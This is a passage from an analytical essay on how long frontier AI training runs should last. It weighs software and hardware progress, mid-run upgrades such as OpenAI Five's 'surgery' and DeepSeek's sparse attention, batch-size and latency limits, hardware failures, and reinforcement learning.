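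The case for waiting is less clear for data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of the improvement in newer models comes from data aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code, whereas Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages and can probably answer more questions about obscure internet forums. A developer may be able to add such data late in a run, so it has less reason to delay the run for better data than for a new model design.

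### Faster research with AI

All these estimates describe the past, when people did most of the research. AI companies now report that their own systems speed up their research, which is a reason to expect faster software progress.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In his model, this requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each chip to do more work on the tasks that AI can already do. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. Even when AI can do nearly all of them, there is too little computing power unless AI also becomes more efficient.

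The condition for efficiency depends on this ratio:

**growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labor**

When the ratio of efficiency growth to research growth is above 1, each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to support the next doubling. Tadepalli combines four estimates to get an efficiency growth rate of 0.92, or a factor of 2.5 a year. He uses staff numbers at AI companies to estimate that research labor grows at a rate of 0.86. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.07, barely above the threshold. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability.

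Progress could speed up a lot without becoming self-sustaining. If AI doubled the growth rate of research labor and the ratio stayed the same, software progress would eventually rise from 2.5 to 6.3 times a year, and the optimal run length would fall from 9.8 months to 5.6. These figures are only illustrative, because Tadepalli mainly measures how efficiently AI models run after training, and his model ignores the compute that researchers need for experiments and training runs.

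That omission could be serious. If the benefits of the best new methods appear only in large runs, automated researchers will need large runs to discover those methods, however quickly they can write code. Ho thinks this bottleneck makes a self-sustaining acceleration less likely than not, but he does expect AI to speed up progress. Data may be easier to improve. Patel and Han relay an argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could train models on data selected in many different ways and compare the results.

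The formula still holds if the rate of progress is rising. It is derived from the trade-off between starting now and starting slightly later, so it uses the rate on the starting date. A developer that expects software progress to rise from 3 to 10 times a year by 2028 could reasonably plan an 8.6-month run starting now and a 4.6-month run starting in 2028.

### What a buyer gains by waiting for better chips

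Hardware progress is slower and less uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates are 1.35 and 1.49 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about 1.5 times a year over six decades.

Part of the apparent improvement in chips comes from using less precise numbers. Gundlach compares a Google TPU v3 device, which cost $8 an hour in 2019 and peaked at 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with an H100, which cost $3.44 an hour in 2024 and peaked at almost 2 × 10¹⁵. Speed per dollar rose 11-fold in five years, or about 1.6 times a year. But the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers, while the TPU figure is for 16-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers on both, the gain is about 5.5-fold, or 1.4 times a year, which is close to Epoch AI's rate. Developers can switch to lower precision only a few more times before the numbers become too crude to train with.

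The formula also treats hardware progress as smooth, whereas new chip generations arrive every one to two years. If price-performance grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, a two-year step improves it by a factor of 1.82. Suppose a developer has a deadline a year away and knows that a new generation with this improvement is coming. The next table shows the effective compute the developer would get by waiting for the new chips, relative to starting now with the old ones.

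| New chips arrive in | Methods do not improve | Methods improve 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.37 | 1.80 |
| 6 months | 0.91 | 1.58 |
| 9 months | 0.46 | 1.04 |

With fixed methods, waiting for new chips is worthwhile only if they are less than about five and a half months away. With software progress, a longer wait is worthwhile. Just after a new chip generation arrives, the developer has little hardware progress to wait for, so the best run length is closer to the 10.9 months that software progress alone would give.

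These numbers hold only if the developer can buy the new chips on the day they arrive, at a price that follows the trend. Developers can't count on either in 2026, because chips and memory are in short supply. A buyer who waits for the next generation may have to queue for it and lose months of training time.

Shortages can also raise chip prices, and if prices rise as fast as chip speed, waiting brings no hardware gain. If computing speed becomes 20% more expensive each year and software improves threefold each year, the optimal run length rises to 13.1 months, because a developer that waits can buy less computing speed with the same money.

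Renters can benefit from falling prices even if they keep using the same type of chip. Gundlach's H100 price for 2024 was $3.44 an hour, while the Olmo 3 developers used $2, and Denain and Wu's 2026 study assumed between $1.50 and $3.00 for each chip. These figures don't reliably show how far prices fell, because the first is a public price for renting on demand and the others are rough estimates of what larger users pay. The contracts a renter can get are a better guide. If a supplier offers the same chips for 10% less in three months, the saving is equivalent to hardware improving about 1.5-fold a year.

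A developer that already owns its chips doesn't get better hardware by leaving them idle. Only better methods can justify a later start, so its optimal run is longer than a chip buyer's. That run lasts 25.5 months if software improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, 10.9 months at a factor of 3, and 5.2 months at a factor of 10.

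## Can better chips and methods join a run already under way?

If a developer can switch training methods at a checkpoint, and a new method works as well in an old run as in a new one, there is no reason to delay the start of a run for it. The case for waiting depends on the assumption that a run keeps the methods it started with.

A checkpoint contains the model's parameters and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts them. None of this depends on particular machines, so developers can change the chips fairly easily. They can also change the data. The model's structure is much harder to change because training has fitted the parameters to it.

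### Chips and number formats

To add chips of the same kind, a developer has to divide the work again. Groups of chips can process different data, hold different layers of the model or each handle part of a layer. LLM-jp, a Japanese project that builds open language models, timed the workable divisions on whatever machines it had and used the fastest, without changing the model or the amount of data per step (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). Olmo 3's developers doubled their chips 9.5 days into pretraining. Epoch AI assumes that frontier developers can do the same with newly bought chips. It expects this to take "engineering effort" but gives no example.

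A run can also move to a new generation of chips. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started with Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the model's pretraining on Nvidia B300 chips, using an 8-bit number format called MXFP8. The model's prediction error on Cursor's own code fell steadily.

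Developers shape models to their hardware, so a model designed for older chips might leave some of the memory or speed of newer ones unused. LLM-jp, for example, made one of its models wide and shallow because this led to larger matrix multiplications, which ran more efficiently on its chips. But the lost efficiency would have to be large to cancel the benefit of newer chips. If new chips offer 1.82 times the price-performance, as in the earlier example of a two-year step, and the old model achieves 20% lower utilization on them than a new design would, the developer still gets 1.46 times as much compute per dollar.

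Developers can also change the number format. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3.1 model in an 8-bit format called UE8M0, starting from a checkpoint of the earlier V3. DeepSeek found that some attention parameters in the next release, V3.1-Terminus, did not conform to the format, and left the correction for a later model. A larger change could be much harder. One reader of Epoch AI's original article on run length argued that if chips came to favor models with one-bit parameters, developers would have to discard most of their old models.

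### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the parameters. A high rate early in the run helps the model improve quickly, and a low rate at the end lets it settle. For years, most language model developers used a cosine schedule, in which the rate rises to a peak and then falls along a cosine curve, typically to 10% of the peak by the planned end of the run.

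This makes a run awkward to extend. Suppose a developer plans a 100-day run and then decides to train for 200 days. On day 100 the learning rate is at 10% of its peak, which is too low for much further progress. If the developer had planned for 200 days, the rate would be at 55%. Raising the rate again makes the model's error jump, and training recovers slowly. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) confirmed in experiments on small models that a cosine schedule gives the best result only when it is the same length as the run.

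The same experiments tested an alternative that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. A developer can save a checkpoint before the cooldown and later resume from it at the full rate. With a cooldown of 20% of the steps, the results matched those of a cosine schedule. A model with a billion parameters, for example, had an average test score of 46.23, compared with 46.26 for cosine. The best cooldown followed this rule:

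**learning rate = peak × (1 − √(share of the cooldown completed))**

The rate therefore halves in the first quarter of the cooldown and falls more gradually after that.

LLM-jp chose a constant learning rate because its total amount of training might change. During the first 6.3 trillion tokens of pretraining for its 8-billion-parameter model, it made finished versions at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each came from a separate branch with a cooldown of about 0.21 trillion tokens, while the main run continued at the full rate. The two early branches added about 7% to the training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar schedule on a much larger scale, with a constant rate for most of a 32-trillion-token run, followed by a fall to a tenth of the peak.

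Constant learning rates have drawbacks too. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) found that a carefully tuned cosine schedule did better at both run lengths tested. In a test on a model with 125 million parameters, the best peak rate was also half as high for the longest run as for the shorter ones, so a developer that extends a run may have been training at too high a rate.

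The length of the cooldown may also matter. In *IMU-1* (2026), a 20% cooldown matched cosine, while 10% and 30% did worse. But the 10% cooldown also did worse than no cooldown, which suggests some of these differences are noise.

These penalties are all small, so a developer that wants the option of a longer run can choose a constant learning rate at the start and lose little. Extending a model that has already finished a cosine schedule is still harder. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) cites 2025 experiments by Singh and colleagues in which schedules that never raised the learning rate again consistently beat repeated cosine cycles.

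### New data

LLM-jp improved its training data partway through a run. It trained the model on the best collection it had for 6.3 trillion tokens, then on one with more mathematics and code for another 4.2 trillion.

To choose the new data, the team took a checkpoint at 3.8 trillion tokens and ran eight training trials from it, each with a different combination of five possible changes. Only the extra mathematics brought a clear improvement, and only on one of the two sets of tests. Each trial used about 210 billion tokens, so the eight together used 16% as many tokens as the model's whole pretraining. Choosing a change of data can therefore take a lot of extra training, even though making the change during a run is technically easy.

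Patel and Han's experiments suggest that most recent progress has come from data. If so, a developer can get much of the benefit of waiting by adding new data to a run that has already started. The new data can improve only the training that remains, but this limit may matter less because developers often save their best data for the end.

### New architectures and larger models

Adding a new part to a trained model is risky. If the new part's parameters start at random values, they feed noise into the rest of the model, and training then makes large corrections that can destroy what the model has already learned.

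OpenAI found ways around this while training OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call these methods "surgery". To widen a layer, they gave the new units random incoming connections but set their outgoing connections to zero, so the model at first behaved exactly as before. Training could then adjust the outgoing connections wherever the new units proved useful.

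This exact method did not work for the LSTM at the center of the model, because its output feeds back into itself. To double the LSTM from 2,048 to 4,096 units, the team started the new connections at random values small enough not to hurt the model's play. After each operation, the team set the learning rate to zero for several hours so that the optimizer's running averages could adjust. The team could rarely remove anything from the model, so it kept obsolete inputs and held them at constant values.

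Language model developers have made a different kind of change to attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. In ordinary attention, the work grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek replaced it with sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects 2,048 earlier tokens and the model ignores the rest. DeepSeek made the switch in two steps:

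1. It froze the rest of the model and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict which earlier tokens the existing attention relied on most.
2. It then turned on sparse attention and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens.

The model performed about as well as before and was much cheaper to run on long texts. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai made the same change with only 20 billion tokens in the second step, and the changed model also matched the original.

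These switches worked because the new component could learn from the old one. They mainly made the model more efficient to run, rather than helping it learn more from the same training compute. The change from the LSTM to the Transformer, the most valuable architectural change of the past decade, replaced the core of the model, so a new model could reuse little of the old one.

Developers can also enlarge a trained model. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba made a mixture-of-experts model by "upcycling", or copying parts of a trained ordinary model to form the experts. Alibaba then trained it on another 4.5 trillion tokens, compared with 7 trillion for most of the ordinary Qwen2 models. Upcycling does not seem to have become the usual approach. In 2026, LLM-jp trained both an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model from scratch.

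### The Rerun experiment

OpenAI performed more than twenty surgeries on OpenAI Five over ten months. It enlarged the model, added new inputs and actions, and adapted it to new versions of the game. It then trained a second model, Rerun, from scratch with the final design and game version.

Rerun took about two months and 150 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, about 20% of the 770 that OpenAI Five had used by the time of the championship match. (One petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped.

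Much of this difference was unavoidable. OpenAI Five had trained for months on older versions of the game and with settings that the team later improved, and OpenAI could not have designed Rerun without that experience. But wasted early training does not explain why OpenAI Five also leveled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. The old model seems to have had a lasting handicap.

One finding supports this. Because the team could not easily remove parameters, the model still contained 128 numbers left over from an abandoned idea. When a team member set them to zero, the model won about 55% of its games against the unchanged version, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

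Surgery still saved a great deal of time. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10. But OpenAI Five used enough compute for about five runs the size of Rerun, so restarting occasionally might have worked better than restarting every time or never restarting.

Gradual changes also had an advantage. Rerun played worse when it could use an item called Divine Rapier from the start of training, and the team had to ban the item. OpenAI Five, which got access to the item only late in training, did not have this problem.

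### Do old models carry lasting handicaps?

Readers of Epoch AI's original article disagreed about what Rerun means for run length. One said that developers routinely resume training from checkpoints, even after improving their methods, so training would continue through many upgrades for some models. Another cited Rerun and argued that upgrading a model always does it some harm. A change of optimizer, for instance, might permanently harm a model without anyone noticing, because few developers train a second model from scratch to compare.

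Evidence from language models partly supports the optimists. DeepSeek and Z.ai switched large models to sparse attention without visible harm. But both compared the upgraded model with its predecessor. To detect the kind of handicap that Rerun revealed, they would have had to train a new model with sparse attention from the beginning.

Returning to an earlier checkpoint does not always remove a problem. During DeepSeek-V4's training, the model's error sometimes rose suddenly. Going back to a checkpoint helped only temporarily, and the spikes kept recurring until DeepSeek found two techniques that kept training stable.

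Rerun is probably a poor guide to how large the handicap is for language models. OpenAI changed the Rerun model about every two weeks, and new versions of the game made some of the model's old skills obsolete. Most of what a language model learns from text stays useful when the developer adds better text. The game-playing model was also tiny, with about 159 million parameters.

A developer can keep upgrading an old model while improvements are compatible with it, then start a new run when an incompatible improvement is valuable enough. The new run can also use every other improvement made in the meantime. DeepSeek seems to have followed this pattern. It kept building on V3 for about a year, then gave V4 a new architecture, a new optimizer called Muon and more training data.

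### How upgrades change the best run length

The formula for the optimal run length can allow for methods that join midway. Let *m* be the growth rate of methods that can join a run at any time, and *f* the growth rate of everything that stays fixed from the start. For a run from S to T, effective compute is proportional to:

**e^(fS) × ∫ e^(mu) du**

The integral runs from S to T and adds up the training at each moment *u*, using the best compatible methods available at that moment. Setting the derivative with respect to the starting date to zero gives:

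**optimal run length = ln(1 + m/f) / m**

When *m* is close to zero, this becomes 1/*f*, the original formula. The table assumes that software improves by a factor of 3 a year and chips by a factor of 1.35. A buyer purchases all its chips at the start, and an owner uses chips it already has.

| Share of software progress that can join midway | Optimal run for a chip buyer | Optimal run for a chip owner |
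|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 months | 10.9 months |
| Half | 10.9 months | 15.1 months |
| Two-thirds | 12.2 months | 18.0 months |
| All | 16.8 months | No limit |

Patel and Han's results suggest that data's share is roughly two-thirds. If developers can add all better data midway through a run but must settle everything else at the start, the best run for a chip buyer lasts about a year. A chip owner that could add every improvement midway would have no technological reason to start a new run.

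These figures are optimistic because they assume that an upgrade works as well in a partly trained model as in a new one. If the partly trained model had any lasting disadvantage, the best run length would be shorter. Even so, the nine-month figure looks too low for a developer that plans for upgrades from the start.

### What counts as one run

Upgrades also make it hard to say when a run begins and ends. DeepSeek published its report on V3 in December 2024. It later trained the same base model on 839 billion tokens of longer documents to make V3.1, and used that base again for V3.1-Terminus. It then trained on another 946 billion tokens to make V3.2, which it described in December 2025.

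The model therefore developed over a year, but no single stage needed to last nearly that long. Training on the 946 billion tokens for V3.2 would take about eight days at the pace of Olmo 3's pretraining, though DeepSeek's larger model and longer documents would require more computation per token.

Post-training makes the boundaries of a run even less clear. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models from the V3.2 base for areas such as mathematics and programming, then used their outputs to train the final model. Training the specialists took time and compute, but it happened in parallel and produced different models. The boundaries are also unclear in Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5, because a different company had done the original pretraining.

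A model's version number doesn't reliably show whether it came from a new pretraining run. DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3.2 came from the same pretrained model as V3, but V4.1-Flash almost certainly came from a fresh run. It has 552 billion parameters, compared with 284 billion for V4-Flash, uses new pretraining methods, and belongs to what DeepSeek (2026) calls a new architecture family.

Even OpenAI Five's training run has no single agreed length. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the system had been "training continuously" since June 2018. Berner and colleagues describe a single ten-month run but count only 180 days of actual training, because the team sometimes had to restart or return to an earlier version. They also point out that surgery distorts comparisons of compute. The usual method counts compute used before surgery but not compute used before a restart, so a project that restarts after five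 months appears to have used less than one that performs surgery at that point, even if both used the same total.

A technological limit on run length would apply to how long a developer has to keep a particular choice, rather than to the model's whole history. DeepSeek kept most of V3's architecture for about a year but replaced its attention mechanism and added new data during that time, so the limit would apply only to the parts that stayed the same.

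## Can more chips replace more time?

A developer can also keep its methods from going out of date by using more chips to finish the run sooner. The calculations so far assume that doubling the number of chips halves the training time. That is true only up to a point, because some training work has to be done one step after another.

### Steps and batches

Training proceeds in steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and the chips calculate how each parameter should change to reduce the error on that batch. They average the results and update the model. The next step needs the updated parameters, so it can't begin until the current one ends.

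Many chips can work at once within a training step. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips gets a copy of the model and a share of the batch. A developer can then use more chips by making the batch larger, but this saves time only if the model learns enough from the larger batch to need fewer steps.

At first it does. An average over a little text is noisy, and doubling the text makes it more reliable, so each update can go further. Once the average is accurate, more text barely changes it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with this relation:

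**(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1**

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given performance, and E is the number of examples (here, tokens) needed. S_min is the fewest steps that could reach that performance, using very large batches, and E_min is the fewest tokens that could reach it, using very small batches. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min.

Suppose a model needs at least 100,000 steps and at least 10 trillion tokens. The critical batch size is then 100 million tokens. At that batch size, both brackets equal 1, so the run takes 200,000 steps and 20 trillion tokens, twice the minimum of each.

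The table extends this example to other batch sizes. It assumes the developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so the cluster always completes 10,000 steps a day.

| Batch size (tokens) | Chips | Training data | Run length | Chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10,000 | 11 trillion | 110 days | 1.1 million |
| 25 million | 25,000 | 12.5 trillion | 50 days | 1.25 million |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 20 trillion | 20 days | 2 million |
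| 400 million | 400,000 | 50 trillion | 12.5 days | 5 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 110 trillion | 11 days | 11 million |

Going from 10,000 chips to 25,000 shortens the run by 60 days and uses 14% more chip-days, while going from 100,000 to a million shortens it by only nine days and uses 5.5 times as many chip-days. The run will take more than ten days however many chips the developer adds this way.

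This changes the advice for a developer that can rent unlimited chips, which should otherwise wait until the last moment. If chips and methods together improve at a rate of 1.40 a year, the best run in this example lasts about 56 days and gives only 11% more effective compute per dollar than the 110-day run.

### How large batches can be

McCandlish and colleagues estimated the critical batch size from the noise in the updates and found that it varied enormously between tasks. Researchers have since measured it directly for language models.

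Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size more strictly, as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data rather than twice as much. With the amount of data fixed, a model eight times as large could use a batch only about 20% larger. Increasing the data made a much bigger difference. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found the same pattern with a different training setup, and in both studies the critical batch size grew roughly with the square root of the amount of data.

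Under that rule, a run with four times as much data can use batches twice as large, so it still needs twice as many steps. For 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3, the formula from Zhang and colleagues' data gives a batch of about 36 million tokens. This is a long extrapolation, since the model behind the formula trained on at most about 25 billion tokens.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues measured how the critical batch size changes during a run in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took checkpoints of two OLMo models, trained copies with different batch sizes for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did not increase the error. The critical batch size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly and then leveled off at about 17 million tokens. The curves were similar for the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

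A developer can therefore start with small batches and increase their size as training continues. Merrill and colleagues retrained the smaller model this way and reached a slightly lower error in 43% fewer steps. They also found that the noise-based method could underestimate the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, so developers who relied on it may have used needlessly small batches.

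The 2018 relation also wrongly implies that smaller batches always make better use of data, so the most efficient batch would be a single example. In practice, very small batches do worse. In *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, Schaipp (2026) fitted a formula for the best batch size to hundreds of training runs. The size it predicts grows with the amount of data and is about 19 million tokens for a 15-trillion-token run. An older DeepSeek formula that Schaipp uses for comparison gives about 100 million.

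*How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the relation fails when the learning rate is constant, as it now is for most of the training in many runs. Small batches used less data at first, but larger ones later overtook them. However, the experiments used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have put the small batches at a disadvantage, since developers normally lower the rate for smaller batches.

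How well large batches work also depends on the optimizer. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Nvidia with batches of up to 100 million tokens. AdamW, the usual optimizer, did worse at the largest batch sizes, while two newer ones, Muon and SOAP, remained stable and used data efficiently. The largest model tested was a mixture-of-experts with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for each token. Such models tolerate large batches partly because each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens. If the model sends each token to 8 of its 256 experts, a batch of 100 million gives each expert about 3 million.

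*Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) reports that, on a much smaller model than Nvidia's, Muon's advantage over AdamW narrowed at the largest batch sizes. Nvidia's result, however, comes from models closer to frontier scale. With batches of 100 million tokens, a 15-trillion-token run takes 150,000 steps, or about 17 days at ten seconds a step, so batch size alone does not explain why frontier runs last for months.

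A developer can also shorten training by using a smaller model and more data. The extra data allows larger batches, and the smaller model needs less computation per token. In one comparison with large batches, Bergsma and colleagues found that a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter took less time and compute to train than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

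### The minimum time for a step

A developer can also shorten each step by splitting each layer's calculations across several chips, but the layers still have to run in order. Results pass forward through the model, and then corrections pass back.

Epoch AI estimated the resulting delays in its 2024 study of scaling through 2030. A matrix multiplication, the basic calculation in a layer, takes at least 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, however small it is. Combining the results from eight chips in a server adds about 9 more. Each layer repeats this pair of operations eight times per training step, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of about 110 microseconds.

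These delays matter only when training takes very many steps. In one of Epoch AI's limiting cases, a model with 700 trillion parameters trains on 20 tokens per parameter in batches of 60 million tokens, the rumored batch size for GPT-4, which takes about 233 million steps. To finish in nine months, each step can take only a tenth of a second. A model that large has so many layers that passing results through them and back takes about that long, so adding more chips would not shorten the run.

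That run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. In a huge cluster, the chips that share a layer would sit in different servers, so slower communication would lower the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's full range for runs of up to nine months, which allows for batches that grow with the model, is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, studied runs of three months. Their derivation shows how the limit depends on run length:

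1. In their simplified model, each layer needs four operations in sequence, so a step takes at least 4 × layers × latency.
2. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of steps is 20 × parameters ÷ batch size.
3. The time per step multiplied by the number of steps cannot exceed the run length. The largest possible model therefore has (batch size × run length) ÷ (80 × layers × latency) parameters.
4. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or 120 × parameters².

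Combining the last two steps gives:

**maximum training compute = 120 × [(batch size × run length) ÷ (80 × layers × latency)]²**

The limit is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP for a three-month run with batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. When latency is the constraint, extra time helps much more than extra chips because the limit grows with the square of the run length. A six-month run could be four times as large, and a nine-month run nine times as large.

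This limit is still far away. It is about 50,000 times the training compute of Grok 3, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### When moving data wastes the chips

Extra chips become less efficient long before they become useless. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications and additions in the time it takes to load one byte from memory. The matrices it multiplies have to be roughly 900 numbers wide in each dimension to keep it busy. As a developer spreads a model over more chips, each chip gets smaller matrices and spends more time waiting for data.

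Putting different layers on different chips causes another kind of waiting. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers, and the batch moves through in one piece, each group is idle seven-eighths of the time. Splitting the batch into 32 pieces lets several groups work at once and cuts the idle time to 18%, but it also makes the matrices smaller.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulation that searches for the best way to divide a training run among chips. For three-month runs on H100s, once the run reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, utilization fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For mixture-of-experts models, the threshold was 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond these points, more chips would still speed up training, but each would contribute less.

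If frontier compute keeps growing by a factor of 4.2 a year from Grok 3's level, it will reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2027. In the simplified formula, this threshold rises with the square of run length, so a nine-month run could reach nearly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at good utilization, the size Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. At that scale, longer runs may therefore need fewer chips as well as less power.

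These thresholds are very uncertain, mostly because they depend on how fast batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root of compute. Using the cube root, which DeepSeek's data suggest, raises the threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The newer measurements are in between. If batch size grows with the square root of data, and data with the square root of compute, then batch size grows with the fourth root of compute.

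The starting point also looks low. Their standard batch is 4 million tokens, well below the 17 million to 100 million in the newer work. In the simplified formula, making the batch five times as large raises the threshold 25-fold.

Faster links between servers would also help. H100 servers have very fast links between their eight chips but slower links to other servers. In the simulation, extending the fast links to the whole cluster raised the threshold to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 systems extend them to 72 chips. Training runs will therefore probably not suffer a serious loss of efficiency as early as late 2027.

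### Failures

The simulation leaves out chip failures. In ordinary training, every chip has to finish its share before the next step can start, so one failure stops the whole run. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model trained with 480 chips, describes hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers, and after each failure it swapped one in and restarted from the latest checkpoint.

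Larger clusters fail far more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of about 16,000 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused around 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Newer training runs have done better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a job with about 32,000 chips, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 at eight chips per server. The newer job spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. ByteDance reached 97% over three months on 9,600 chips.

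At the newer rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. A million-chip cluster would be interrupted every five minutes. If failures caused all the lost time in the 32,000-chip job, about 4%, and recovery takes as long in a larger cluster, the share of time lost grows in proportion to the number of chips. It would be about 6% with 50,000 chips and 12.5% with 100,000. A million-chip cluster would fail again before it had recovered, and would make no progress unless its healthy chips could keep training while the others restarted.

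Failures may not grow quite this fast. According to *TrainMover* (2024), Meta's 1,024-chip jobs ran for an average of 7.9 hours between failures, compared with 2.7 hours for Llama 3. Llama 3 used sixteen times as many chips, but its failures were only about three times as frequent.

Although Epoch AI counted failures as a reason for shorter runs, a developer that shortens a run by adding chips loses more of its compute to failures. At a constant failure rate per chip, 50,000 chips running for 200 days have the same number of failures as 100,000 chips running for 100 days, but each failure stops twice as many chips in the larger cluster.

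Some faults are hard to notice. A slow chip can hold up thousands of others. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without warning, a problem called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that this caused six of the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and that Google estimated one such event every week or two when it trained Gemini. In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical problems to seven machines, and some investigations took days.

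### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough chips or power in one place can spread a run over several data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Each site processes part of the batch, and the sites exchange their results once per step.

The distance between data centers adds little delay. Epoch AI considered a hypothetical network of data centers across the United States, connected by an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and each exchange of results needs two trips, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, the sites could exchange results about 240 million times in 300 days. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for a training run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, so latency would not be the first constraint.

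The volume of data is a bigger problem. Epoch AI calculated that, for a model with 16 trillion parameters, one exchange would take about five seconds through a single high-end network switch of 2024. At that speed, a 300-day run could reach 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers can install many switches in parallel, and switches keep getting faster. Epoch AI expected connections in 2030 to support runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, and considered the cost modest for such large projects.

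So a developer with enough total capacity across several sites does not have to lengthen its run just because no single site is big enough. But it needs the chips at all the sites to be available at the same time, which may be harder to arrange than the network connecting them.

### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, all the text exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce its own attempts at tasks, one token after another, and often has to wait for programs to run. More chips can produce more attempts at once, but they can't speed up a single attempt much.

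This matters more as reinforcement learning takes up more of the total compute. A comment on the forum post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that reinforcement learning was using almost as much compute as pretraining by the time of Grok 4.

Goedecke's *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* discusses a related puzzle from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Harder tasks need longer attempts, so a developer gets fewer graded results from the same compute. Training should therefore slow as models improve, yet progress does not seem to have slowed.

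Goedecke offers three explanations. Developers may be getting far more out of their chips, often by fixing simple mistakes. People may be unable to judge how fast models are improving once the models are about as intelligent as people, so progress could have slowed without anyone noticing. Some new abilities may come from traits such as persistence, which developers can instill without much more compute.

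These explanations are plausible, but they mostly concern the amount of compute per attempt, which a developer can also cover by buying more chips. The length of an attempt is a different constraint. Suppose learning takes place in rounds, and each round depends on what the model learned in the one before. The training then lasts at least as long as the number of rounds multiplied by the length of an attempt:

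| Length of one attempt | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 42 days |
| 8 hours | 33 days | 333 days |
| 24 hours | 100 days | 2.7 years |

Larger batches can reduce the number of rounds. McCandlish and colleagues expected the useful batch size to be larger in complex reinforcement learning because the results of attempts are noisy. OpenAI's Dota system used batches of more than a million moments of play, from tens of thousands of games running in parallel. But the same diminishing returns apply, and each round still takes as long as its attempts take to finish.

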